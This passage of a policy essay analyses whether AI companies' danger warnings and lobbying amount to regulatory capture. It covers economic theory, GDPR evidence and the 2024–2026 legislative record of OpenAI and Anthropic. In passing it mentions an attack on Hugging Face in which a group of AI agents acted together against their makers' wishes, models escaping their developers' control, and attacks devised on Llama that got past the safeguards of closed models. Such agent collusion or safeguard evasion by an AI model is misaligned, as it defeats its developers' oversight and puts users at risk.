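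Ding does not analyse the case in which every warning reveals the lab's stage exactly, but the example can be adapted to it. B would then always pursue advanced labs and never the others. At a return of 4, the share of advanced labs reporting a finding would fall from 18% to 8%, while the share of other labs doing so would rise from 28% to 33%. The accident risk would fall by 0.048 points, twice as much as before. At a return of 7, it would fall by 0.058 points instead of rising by 0.077, because B would no longer waste effort on labs that were not ahead. Publishing capability results with a warning may therefore make the race less dangerous overall, while making the leading labs more reluctant to report findings.

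That calculation omits two effects of publishing detailed results. The results may help a rival copy the work, which would make accelerating cheaper. They also make the warning a better advertisement, which benefits an advanced lab more than a weaker one. If customers pay enough for proven ability, advanced labs might publish more often than others, the reverse of what Ding predicts.

The Mythos announcement is poor evidence of pursuit, in which a warning leads rivals to speed up their own research. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme a week later, but Ding points out that giving defenders more access is different from speeding up research, and that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-5.5 followed so soon that OpenAI had probably done most of the work before the announcement. Rivals also knew about Mythos from the March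 leak. To identify pursuit, researchers would need to compare what a rival did after a warning with the training plans it had before.

Ding's model does not cover most danger warnings, because they contain no verified finding. Rivals quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, for example, but they learned nothing from it that they could use to catch up with Anthropic. A general warning about AI does little to harm a company's position in the race or to advertise its own AI model, because it lacks the evidence that would impress customers and that competitors most want to know.

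## How safety rules can favour the companies that ask for them

An AI company's safety warning may persuade legislators to regulate the whole industry, even if the warning doesn't increase the company's sales. The company would then profit if the new rules burdened its rivals more than itself. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1970s, mostly in older industries such as airlines, trucking and oil.

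### Why an industry might want regulation

Companies sometimes want regulation, even though they often complain about it. George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can do things no company can, such as forbidding newcomers to enter a market. The companies already there gain enough from this to lobby hard for it, while each consumer loses too little to notice.

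One of Stigler's examples was oil import quotas, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but cash would have attracted new refiners. An industry with political influence therefore tends to ask for limits on entry rather than cash. American airlines had such limits, since the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major carrier to start from its creation in 1938 to the time Stigler was writing.

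Rules that protect incumbents can look like ordinary safety rules. Trucks could damage roads, and by the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. But Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. The number of railway stations a truck serves does not affect how much it damages the road. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where railways had less to fear from trucks, where farmers owned more trucks, and where the roads were better. The link with road quality suggests officials also considered the public interest, although states with more use for trucks may have built better roads.

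Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) added that voters limit what an industry can get, because an official who gives it everything will lose its customers' support. As a simplified example, suppose a product costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. The industry would earn the most at $60, while competition would push the price down to $20. An official who values each dollar that customers gain at half a dollar of profit would choose about $47. The more customers' votes matter, the closer the price comes to $20. Danger warnings could therefore work against a company that wants favours by drawing voters' attention to AI.

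*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later research on how companies influence officials. In some models, a legislature relies on an agency to find out what a company knows, and the company can reward the agency's staff for staying quiet, for example with the prospect of a well-paid job. Lobbyists can also influence an agency by choosing which information to give it. AI regulators are probably more exposed to such influence than most regulators, since developers know far more about their models than anyone else.

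Regulatory capture may result in no rules at all, rather than rules that keep newcomers out. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would leave AI unregulated, weakly regulated or regulated with the wrong priorities. A company that wanted to avoid all regulation would have little reason to warn the public of catastrophe.

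Stigler's claim that regulation is "as a rule" acquired by the industry and run mainly for its benefit now looks too strong. A retrospective in ProMarket, an economics publication, lists this claim first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. According to another ProMarket article, Peltzman, who extended the theory, accepts that it has no role for campaigners such as Greenpeace, who want regulation but own no regulated company.

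### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's account of regulation includes such campaigners. In 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get them removed.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because they sell more when customers cannot buy alcohol legally. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, while the bootleggers can stay quiet in public and have money to spend on keeping it in place. Yandle thought such alliances were most successful when they formed around a widespread public concern.

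The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's story, which leaves the developers as the bootleggers. The roles are less distinct with AI, because an executive may sincerely fear the technology and also stand to profit from regulating it. An executive who warns of the danger is also more useful to the campaign than a bootlegger would be, because legislators take it seriously when a maker admits that its product is dangerous.

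The bootleggers and Baptists theory explains how a rule can attract enough support to pass, but it does not show that the rule is bad. The fact that bootleggers profit from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales does not mean that drinking on Sundays is harmless. The two groups would still disagree about details such as enforcement, since only the Baptists would want the police to arrest bootleggers.

### Raising rivals' costs

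A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this with selling below cost to drive competitors out, which loses money at first in the hope of later profits. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, because they produce less and the market price rises.

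They consider one dominant company and many small rivals. If a rule adds *m* to the rivals' cost of producing each extra unit, their model implies that the dominant company can sell its original output at a price that is higher by:

*m* / (1 + ε / (η(1 − σ)))

Here ε measures how strongly customers cut purchases when the price rises, η measures how strongly rivals expand in response, and σ is the dominant company's market share. If *m* is $4, ε is 0.5, η is 1 and σ is 0.5, the price rises by $2. The dominant company gains if the rule adds less than $2 to its own average cost. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the dominant company could not raise its price and would gain nothing.

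Many safety rules instead impose a fixed cost, which is the same however much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* extends the theory to this case. If every AI developer had to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork, the cost would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 10% for one with sales of $200 million. A newcomer that expected a $15 million profit on sales of $200 million would lose $5 million after paying this cost, so it would stay out of the market.

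The incumbent also pays $20 million, but it keeps customers the newcomer would have taken. It gains if the profit from those customers is more than $20 million. If the newcomer would have taken $200 million of the incumbent's sales, and the incumbent makes a 30% profit on those sales, the rule protects $60 million of profit and leaves the incumbent $40 million better off.

If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the newcomer enters as it would without the rule, and the incumbent pays $20 million without keeping the newcomer out. A charge of 0.2% of revenue on every company would have much the same result.

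| Rule | Newcomer's profit | Change in incumbent's profit compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $15 million | None |
| $20 million for every company | Stays out | +$40 million |
| $20 million for companies above $500 million in revenue | $15 million | −$20 million |
| 0.2% of revenue for every company | $14.6 million | About −$20 million |

Even a rule without an exemption helps an incumbent only in some circumstances. A newcomer that expected a profit of $25 million before the rule would still enter if complying cost $20 million. If three equal incumbents would have shared the $60 million loss from a newcomer's entry, each would pay $20 million to protect $20 million of profit, so none would gain. Several large developers compete at the frontier of AI, which weakens each one's reason to lobby for such a rule.

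A company that already does what the rule requires gains more from it. If the incumbent would spend the $20 million on safety anyway, the rule adds nothing to its costs, and it keeps the full $60 million. Critics are therefore suspicious when a developer proposes its own voluntary commitments as the legal standard, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki did in September 2026. But a company that sincerely cares about safety would want the same rule, to stop careless rivals from undercutting it.

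### Details that decide who gains

An exemption based on size protects newcomers but can discourage them from growing. If the newcomer in the example kept earning 7.5% on its sales, its profit would reach $37.5 million just below the $500 million threshold and fall to $17.5 million just above it. Its profit would not return to $37.5 million until its sales reached about $767 million. Phasing in the cost as a company grows would avoid this sudden drop.

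Legislators often base the threshold on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that models improve so fast that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover ordinary models from smaller companies. He also notes that many existing thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to later stages of training. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of particular models. This would spare most newcomers, but it could miss a small company that built something dangerous.

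Licensing is the strictest barrier, since a company without a licence cannot operate, however much it is willing to spend. Officials may go very far in refusing newcomers, as they did with airlines. In trucking, Stigler found that the number of federally licensed carriers fell steadily even as freight grew and more than 5,000 applications arrived each year. A licence that any company can get by passing a published test would be much less useful to incumbents than one that officials grant at their discretion.

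Liability has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing $1 billion of damage. If one is worth $50 billion, it would pay an average of $10 million a year. The other, worth $100 million, could lose no more than $100 million, so it would pay an average of only $1 million a year and have less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but it would cost each company at least $10 million a year, which is two-thirds of the newcomer's profit in the earlier example.

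Protection from liability can favour large companies too. Ball proposes that private bodies, supervised by the government, certify developers that volunteer, and that the law protect certified developers from some lawsuits when customers misuse their models. If certification cost $20 million whatever a company's size, small developers could still operate but might not be able to afford the protection.

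Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, raise the hardest problem. Ball notes that their developers often cannot monitor how people use them or stop users from removing their safeguards. A law requiring every developer to do both would in effect ban open release, and companies that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competition. The law could still be justified. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes how researchers used Meta's openly released Llama model to devise attacks that also got past the safeguards of closed models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

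### Evidence from data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful test because it placed demanding rules on companies of very different sizes. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

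The overall increase in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Compliance costs are one possible cause of the increase, and customers' fear of penalties is another. In the 2020 working paper, websites facing larger potential penalties dropped more vendors, which suggests that some small vendors lost business because of this fear. Similarly, a bank that feared a fine for using an unsafe AI model might choose the best-known developer, even if the law exempted smaller ones.

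Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that research on the GDPR largely, though not universally, documented harm to companies, including to competition and innovation. The research also documented some real improvements in privacy. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, a law review article, also describes worrying signs for start-ups. But Johnson warns that researchers need companies the law did not affect for comparison, and these are hard to find.

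A rule can favour big companies even if nobody designed it to, so none of this shows that large technology companies asked for the GDPR to weaken their rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two American examples from Peltzman of rules that have health or safety benefits but also favour large companies. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is much easier for an established manufacturer than for a small one, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

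### The argument about AI

Vipra and Korinek apply this reasoning to AI. They note that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had asked for more regulation, and warn that regulation could strengthen the position of companies that can easily afford to comply. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had cited the GDPR as a model for AI rules, and some analysts suspected that Google wanted the same advantage over smaller companies again.

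However, Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly even without regulation, because training a model costs a great deal and serving each extra customer costs little. A compliance bill of $20 million would probably not stop a newcomer that could raise $1 billion for training. It would matter more to companies making smaller models, a market in which competition is strong. Rules that apply only to the most capable models therefore probably do less to protect incumbents than critics fear.

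Vipra and Korinek argue that market concentration could make AI safer or more dangerous. A few companies are easier to monitor than many and under less pressure to rush, but their larger profits would let them build powerful models sooner. They conclude that governments should keep the market open to newcomers and hold the leading developers to high safety standards, perhaps through licences.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, sees "enormous potential" for powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly through AI safety rules, and argues for caution. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and would rely mostly on existing laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, because new laws for each technology tend to entrench incumbents. That approach would leave lobbyists less to influence, but courts mostly act after the harm has happened.

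### Telling capture from support for a costly rule

Calling a rule captured implies that a better rule was possible. Engstrom (2013) notes that the usual definition requires some idea of the public interest, and of what policy would have looked like without the industry's influence. The definition in Carpenter and Moss (2014), *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also requires that the industry intended the shift away from the public interest and helped to cause it. Wallach, reviewing the book, agrees that most accusations of capture never show that the industry helped to cause such a shift.

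The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 249 cases fitting known patterns of capture in 100 news articles about AI policy. This is good evidence that companies try to shape the rules. But the articles covered major summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when lobbying was likely to be in the news, and counting attempts at influence does not show whether they changed the rules or made them worse.

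The earlier example shows how a rule can enrich an incumbent and still be worth having. Suppose that keeping the newcomer out costs customers $90 million a year and the newcomer its $15 million profit, while the incumbent gains $40 million. Customers and the two companies are then $65 million a year worse off in total. If the rule also reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $100 million of expected damage a year, for a net benefit of $35 million.

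If the newcomer's models were harmless, exempting it would be better still. The rule would prevent the same damage and cost only the incumbent's $20 million, so the net benefit would be $80 million. An incumbent that fought this exemption would seem to want protection from competition. But if half the reduction in risk came from regulating the newcomer, the exemption would cut the net benefit to $30 million, and a company that cared only about the public could reasonably oppose it.

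A company's response to changes in a proposed rule is therefore more informative than its support for regulation in general.

| Feature of the rule | Company seeking protection from rivals | Company that thinks the rule is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts small developers whose models pose little danger | Opposes it | Accepts it |
| Requires more than the company already does | Resists it | Accepts it if the benefit seems worth the cost |
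| Costs the company more than its rivals | Opposes it | May still support it |
| Gives outsiders power to inspect and penalise the company | Tries to weaken it | Accepts it |

Each of these tests can mislead. A sincere company may oppose a stricter requirement because it thinks the rule is badly written, and a selfish one may accept a moderately expensive law to avoid a harsher one. A company's consistent record across several proposals, or a difference between its public statements and its private requests, is stronger evidence of its motives. To find out whether lobbying changed a law, researchers can compare successive drafts with the company's letters and meeting records to see which of its requests lawmakers adopted.

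## What the companies have lobbied for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Anthropic has backed more AI safety laws than the other large developers, though it tried to soften some of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the strictest state bill and have generally wanted Congress to limit state regulation of AI.

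### Europe, California and New York

Most AI safety laws apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Some also set a minimum cost or revenue, which exempts small companies.

| Law or bill | Status | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | All makers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above about 10²⁵ operations | Document the model. Above the threshold, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents |
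| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models using over 10²⁶ operations and costing over $100 million to train | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
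| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | After amendment, much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Manage risks, undergo independent audits, report incidents |

OpenAI lobbied for lighter requirements in the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Perrigo obtained a paper that the company had sent to European officials in 2022 and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. In May 2023 Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat within days. The EU later published a voluntary code that companies can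 follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

SB 1047 was a harder test because it would have let California's attorney general sue developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI said that Congress should regulate frontier safety and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Meta feared that developers who released models openly would be liable for what other people did with them. Musk supported the bill, even though it would probably have covered his company xAI.

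In July 2024 Anthropic proposed removing from California's SB 1047 the state's power to enforce the law before a catastrophe happened, and dropping a planned new regulator. Legislators made some of the changes it wanted. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic may have sincerely believed that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, but the changes it won weakened the part of the bill that would have constrained it most.

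SB 53 is less demanding, with no audit requirement and a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to its main duties. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and that after the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". OpenAI had earlier asked Newsom to count companies as complying with state rules if they followed the EU code or had agreements with federal agencies. While legislators were considering the bill, OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, whose advocacy group Encode was campaigning for it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, while Calvin considered the subpoena an attempt at intimidation.

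New York's RAISE Act originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, worried in June 2025 that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version, closer to SB 53, that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

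### Sacks against Clark

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, was replying to a post by Clark (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

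Several facts support the accusation. SB 53 turned practices that Anthropic already followed, such as publishing a safety framework, into legal duties for its rivals. Start-ups might have to follow different rules in many states, while Anthropic could afford lawyers to handle all of those rules. A company that at first supported exempting small developers could also ask legislators to lower the threshold at which the rules apply once the public was frightened enough.

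Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration in many areas. He told Bloomberg that the company would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help the whole industry and avoid the sort of overreaction that had held back nuclear power. A week later, Amodei added in a statement that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

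Amodei's reply answers most of the charge as it applies to SB 53. The law put its heaviest duties on Anthropic's large rivals, most of which had already published safety policies, so it added little to their costs. Many state AI bills also dealt with deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children, and Anthropic had not led the campaign on those issues. Amodei has been fairly consistent about small developers, and Lawfare observes that he repeatedly asks legislators to spare companies that are not working at the frontier.

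Ball is wary of a central AI regulator because industries might capture it, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades. They have more often used existing rules to their advantage. But SB 53 cost Anthropic very little, so the company's support for the law is not strong evidence of sincerity either.

### Overriding state laws

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can save companies from following fifty sets of rules, but it can also remove strict state rules without replacing them.

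In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support federal pre-emption of state AI laws. OpenAI suggested that companies could work voluntarily with a federal agency in return for relief from those laws. That summer Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pushing for the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times because it would have stopped states from acting while Congress had no plan of its own. Anthropic was therefore opposing two of its own large investors, Amazon and Google. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

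OpenAI published a proposal for federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified the pre-emption of state rules far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. Congress could therefore have removed state rules long before anyone had worked out how their replacement would operate.

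Anthropic's proposal followed eight days later, with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January Amodei had still thought transparency laws were the right place to start. He now wanted something like the system for approving aircraft. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), the proposal would require outside tests of models above a computing threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model based on the results, with safeguards against political favouritism.

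### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress in confidence. The draft makes it possible to compare the company's private requests with its public statements.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Department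 of Commerce.

The department could not then stop the model on its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that it would have to persuade a federal court to do so, and the court would give no special weight to the opinion of the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

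Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin had introduced in July with Democratic support. Both would have required independent evaluation and overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Anthropic's draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, so developers could have chosen the least demanding one. It also gave the department no power to set standards later, and would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought it handled security, escaped models and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act.

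Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the damage threshold came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as great as stopping a model. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers at work or from chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that a workplace accident does limited damage, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

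Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, since the government had blacklisted it that spring and later interrupted access to one of its models. But the draft was weaker than Amodei's June proposal that the government should be able to block a model based on outside tests. Cimino also said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. A law with self-certified evaluators and no power to set standards would not have met that condition.

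Anthropic promised to revise the pre-emption language in its draft bill after safety advocates protested, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A month earlier, in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had demanded, at a minimum, binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Anthropic's draft only partly met the demand for independent audits, because it let companies choose and pay self-certified auditors.

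### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's public requests had become more ambitious by then. In his September essay, he argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which might outrun people's ability to control it. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could act together against their makers' wishes. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two would now be useful because researchers could study such behaviour in existing models.

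His plan had three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and governments require rivals to do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and its allies seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, including ways to verify compliance.

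The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from limiting supply to raise prices. Permission to slow down together could therefore be valuable even to a company that did not care about safety.

OpenAI was asking for much the same thing. ABC News reported that its representatives said they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, and that independent auditors should check developers' work if the government would not regulate. Some of the pressure came from staff. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress, though they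 did not ask for a slowdown yet.

Anthropic had the most obvious interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its competitors, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. He asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

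Whether the leader would gain depends on how the limit worked. Suppose the leader has 100 points of ability, its closest rival has 94, and each gains 3 points a month, so the rival is two months behind. If a rule limited every company to 1 point a month, the rival would still be 6 points behind but would need six months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's advantage in time would triple. If the rule instead applied that limit only beyond 100 points, the rival would reach 100 after two months, when the leader had 102. The rival would still be two months behind, but the difference in quality would have shrunk from 6 points to 2, which should make it easier for the rival to win customers.

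A third company outside the agreement would benefit under either rule. If it had 85 points and kept gaining 3 a month, it would catch a leader restricted to 1 a month in seven and a half months. Amodei has therefore argued for keeping advanced chips away from China while seeking an agreement with it. Restricting chips suits Anthropic commercially, but it would also be necessary for a slowdown to work.

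Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI improving itself, and control over the general pace of development. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

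A waiting period for each new model works much like the second rule in the example, so it would probably not lengthen Anthropic's lead. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is consistent with the externality problem, and shows how much of the delay Anthropic was willing to accept alone. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative National Review, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

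Parekh reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that by this time Amodei favoured a federal minimum that states could exceed. That was a considerable change from the leaked draft. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, but Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, which made a bill overriding strict state laws less likely to pass.

### The federal bills of December 2026

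*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.
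- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act resembles Amodei's proposals in several respects, but it would add the cost of liability. The MONITOR Act would revive the kind of licensing that Altman recommended in 2023 and rejected in 2025. Liability and licensing will test OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for regulation. The White House, acting without Congress, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

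### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though much of it went to issues other than AI. The disclosures list subjects and bills but seldom include what a company asked for.

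The companies' executives and investors have spent much more on elections, largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed official filings for the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that it aimed to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and supports tighter regulation.

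Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, including $20 million announced in July 2026, on condition that the money was not used for elections. The $20 million was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta had set up its own committees in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

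Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, about 42%, on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, with Leading the Future opposing him and Public First's side supporting him. He lost in June but said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million by 26 October and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to closely contested general-election races. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

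Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly across the country, so the losses do not show that voters were punishing these candidates for their position on AI.

The spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies as a group use fear to obtain regulation. Some of the industry's richest donors paid to defeat the author of a safety law. Brockman, OpenAI's president, spent heavily to prevent strict regulation. He gave his own money, so the donation doesn't prove OpenAI's policy, but the company had also asked for relief from state laws.

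### How experts think companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts and found more worry about weak regulation than excessive regulation. They also asked how the industry exerts its influence in the United States, and counted how many experts mentioned each method.

| Method | Interviews mentioning it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
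| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Influence through status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Danger warnings would mainly count as agenda-setting, since they affect which problems legislators discuss. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a method, not how well it works. The sample was small, and the interviews predate most of the events of 2025 and 2026.

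Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that safety language could reduce regulation. In their account, companies present evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases as protection for the public, which directs officials towards voluntary standards the industry controls. They argue similarly that companies can use privacy technology, such as artificial data that imitates real people's records, to place their activities outside existing laws. Their concern is nearly the reverse of Sacks's, because they predict too little binding regulation rather than too much.

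Some recent proposals fit Yew and Judge's account. Anthropic's leaked draft relied on self-certified evaluators, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wanted to build legal standards from commitments that the developers had written themselves. SB 53 partly supports the account because it lets each company write its own framework, but it also counts against it because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Yew and Judge explain how safety work can help companies avoid regulation but do not measure how often it does, so their account does not show that companies do safety work for that reason.

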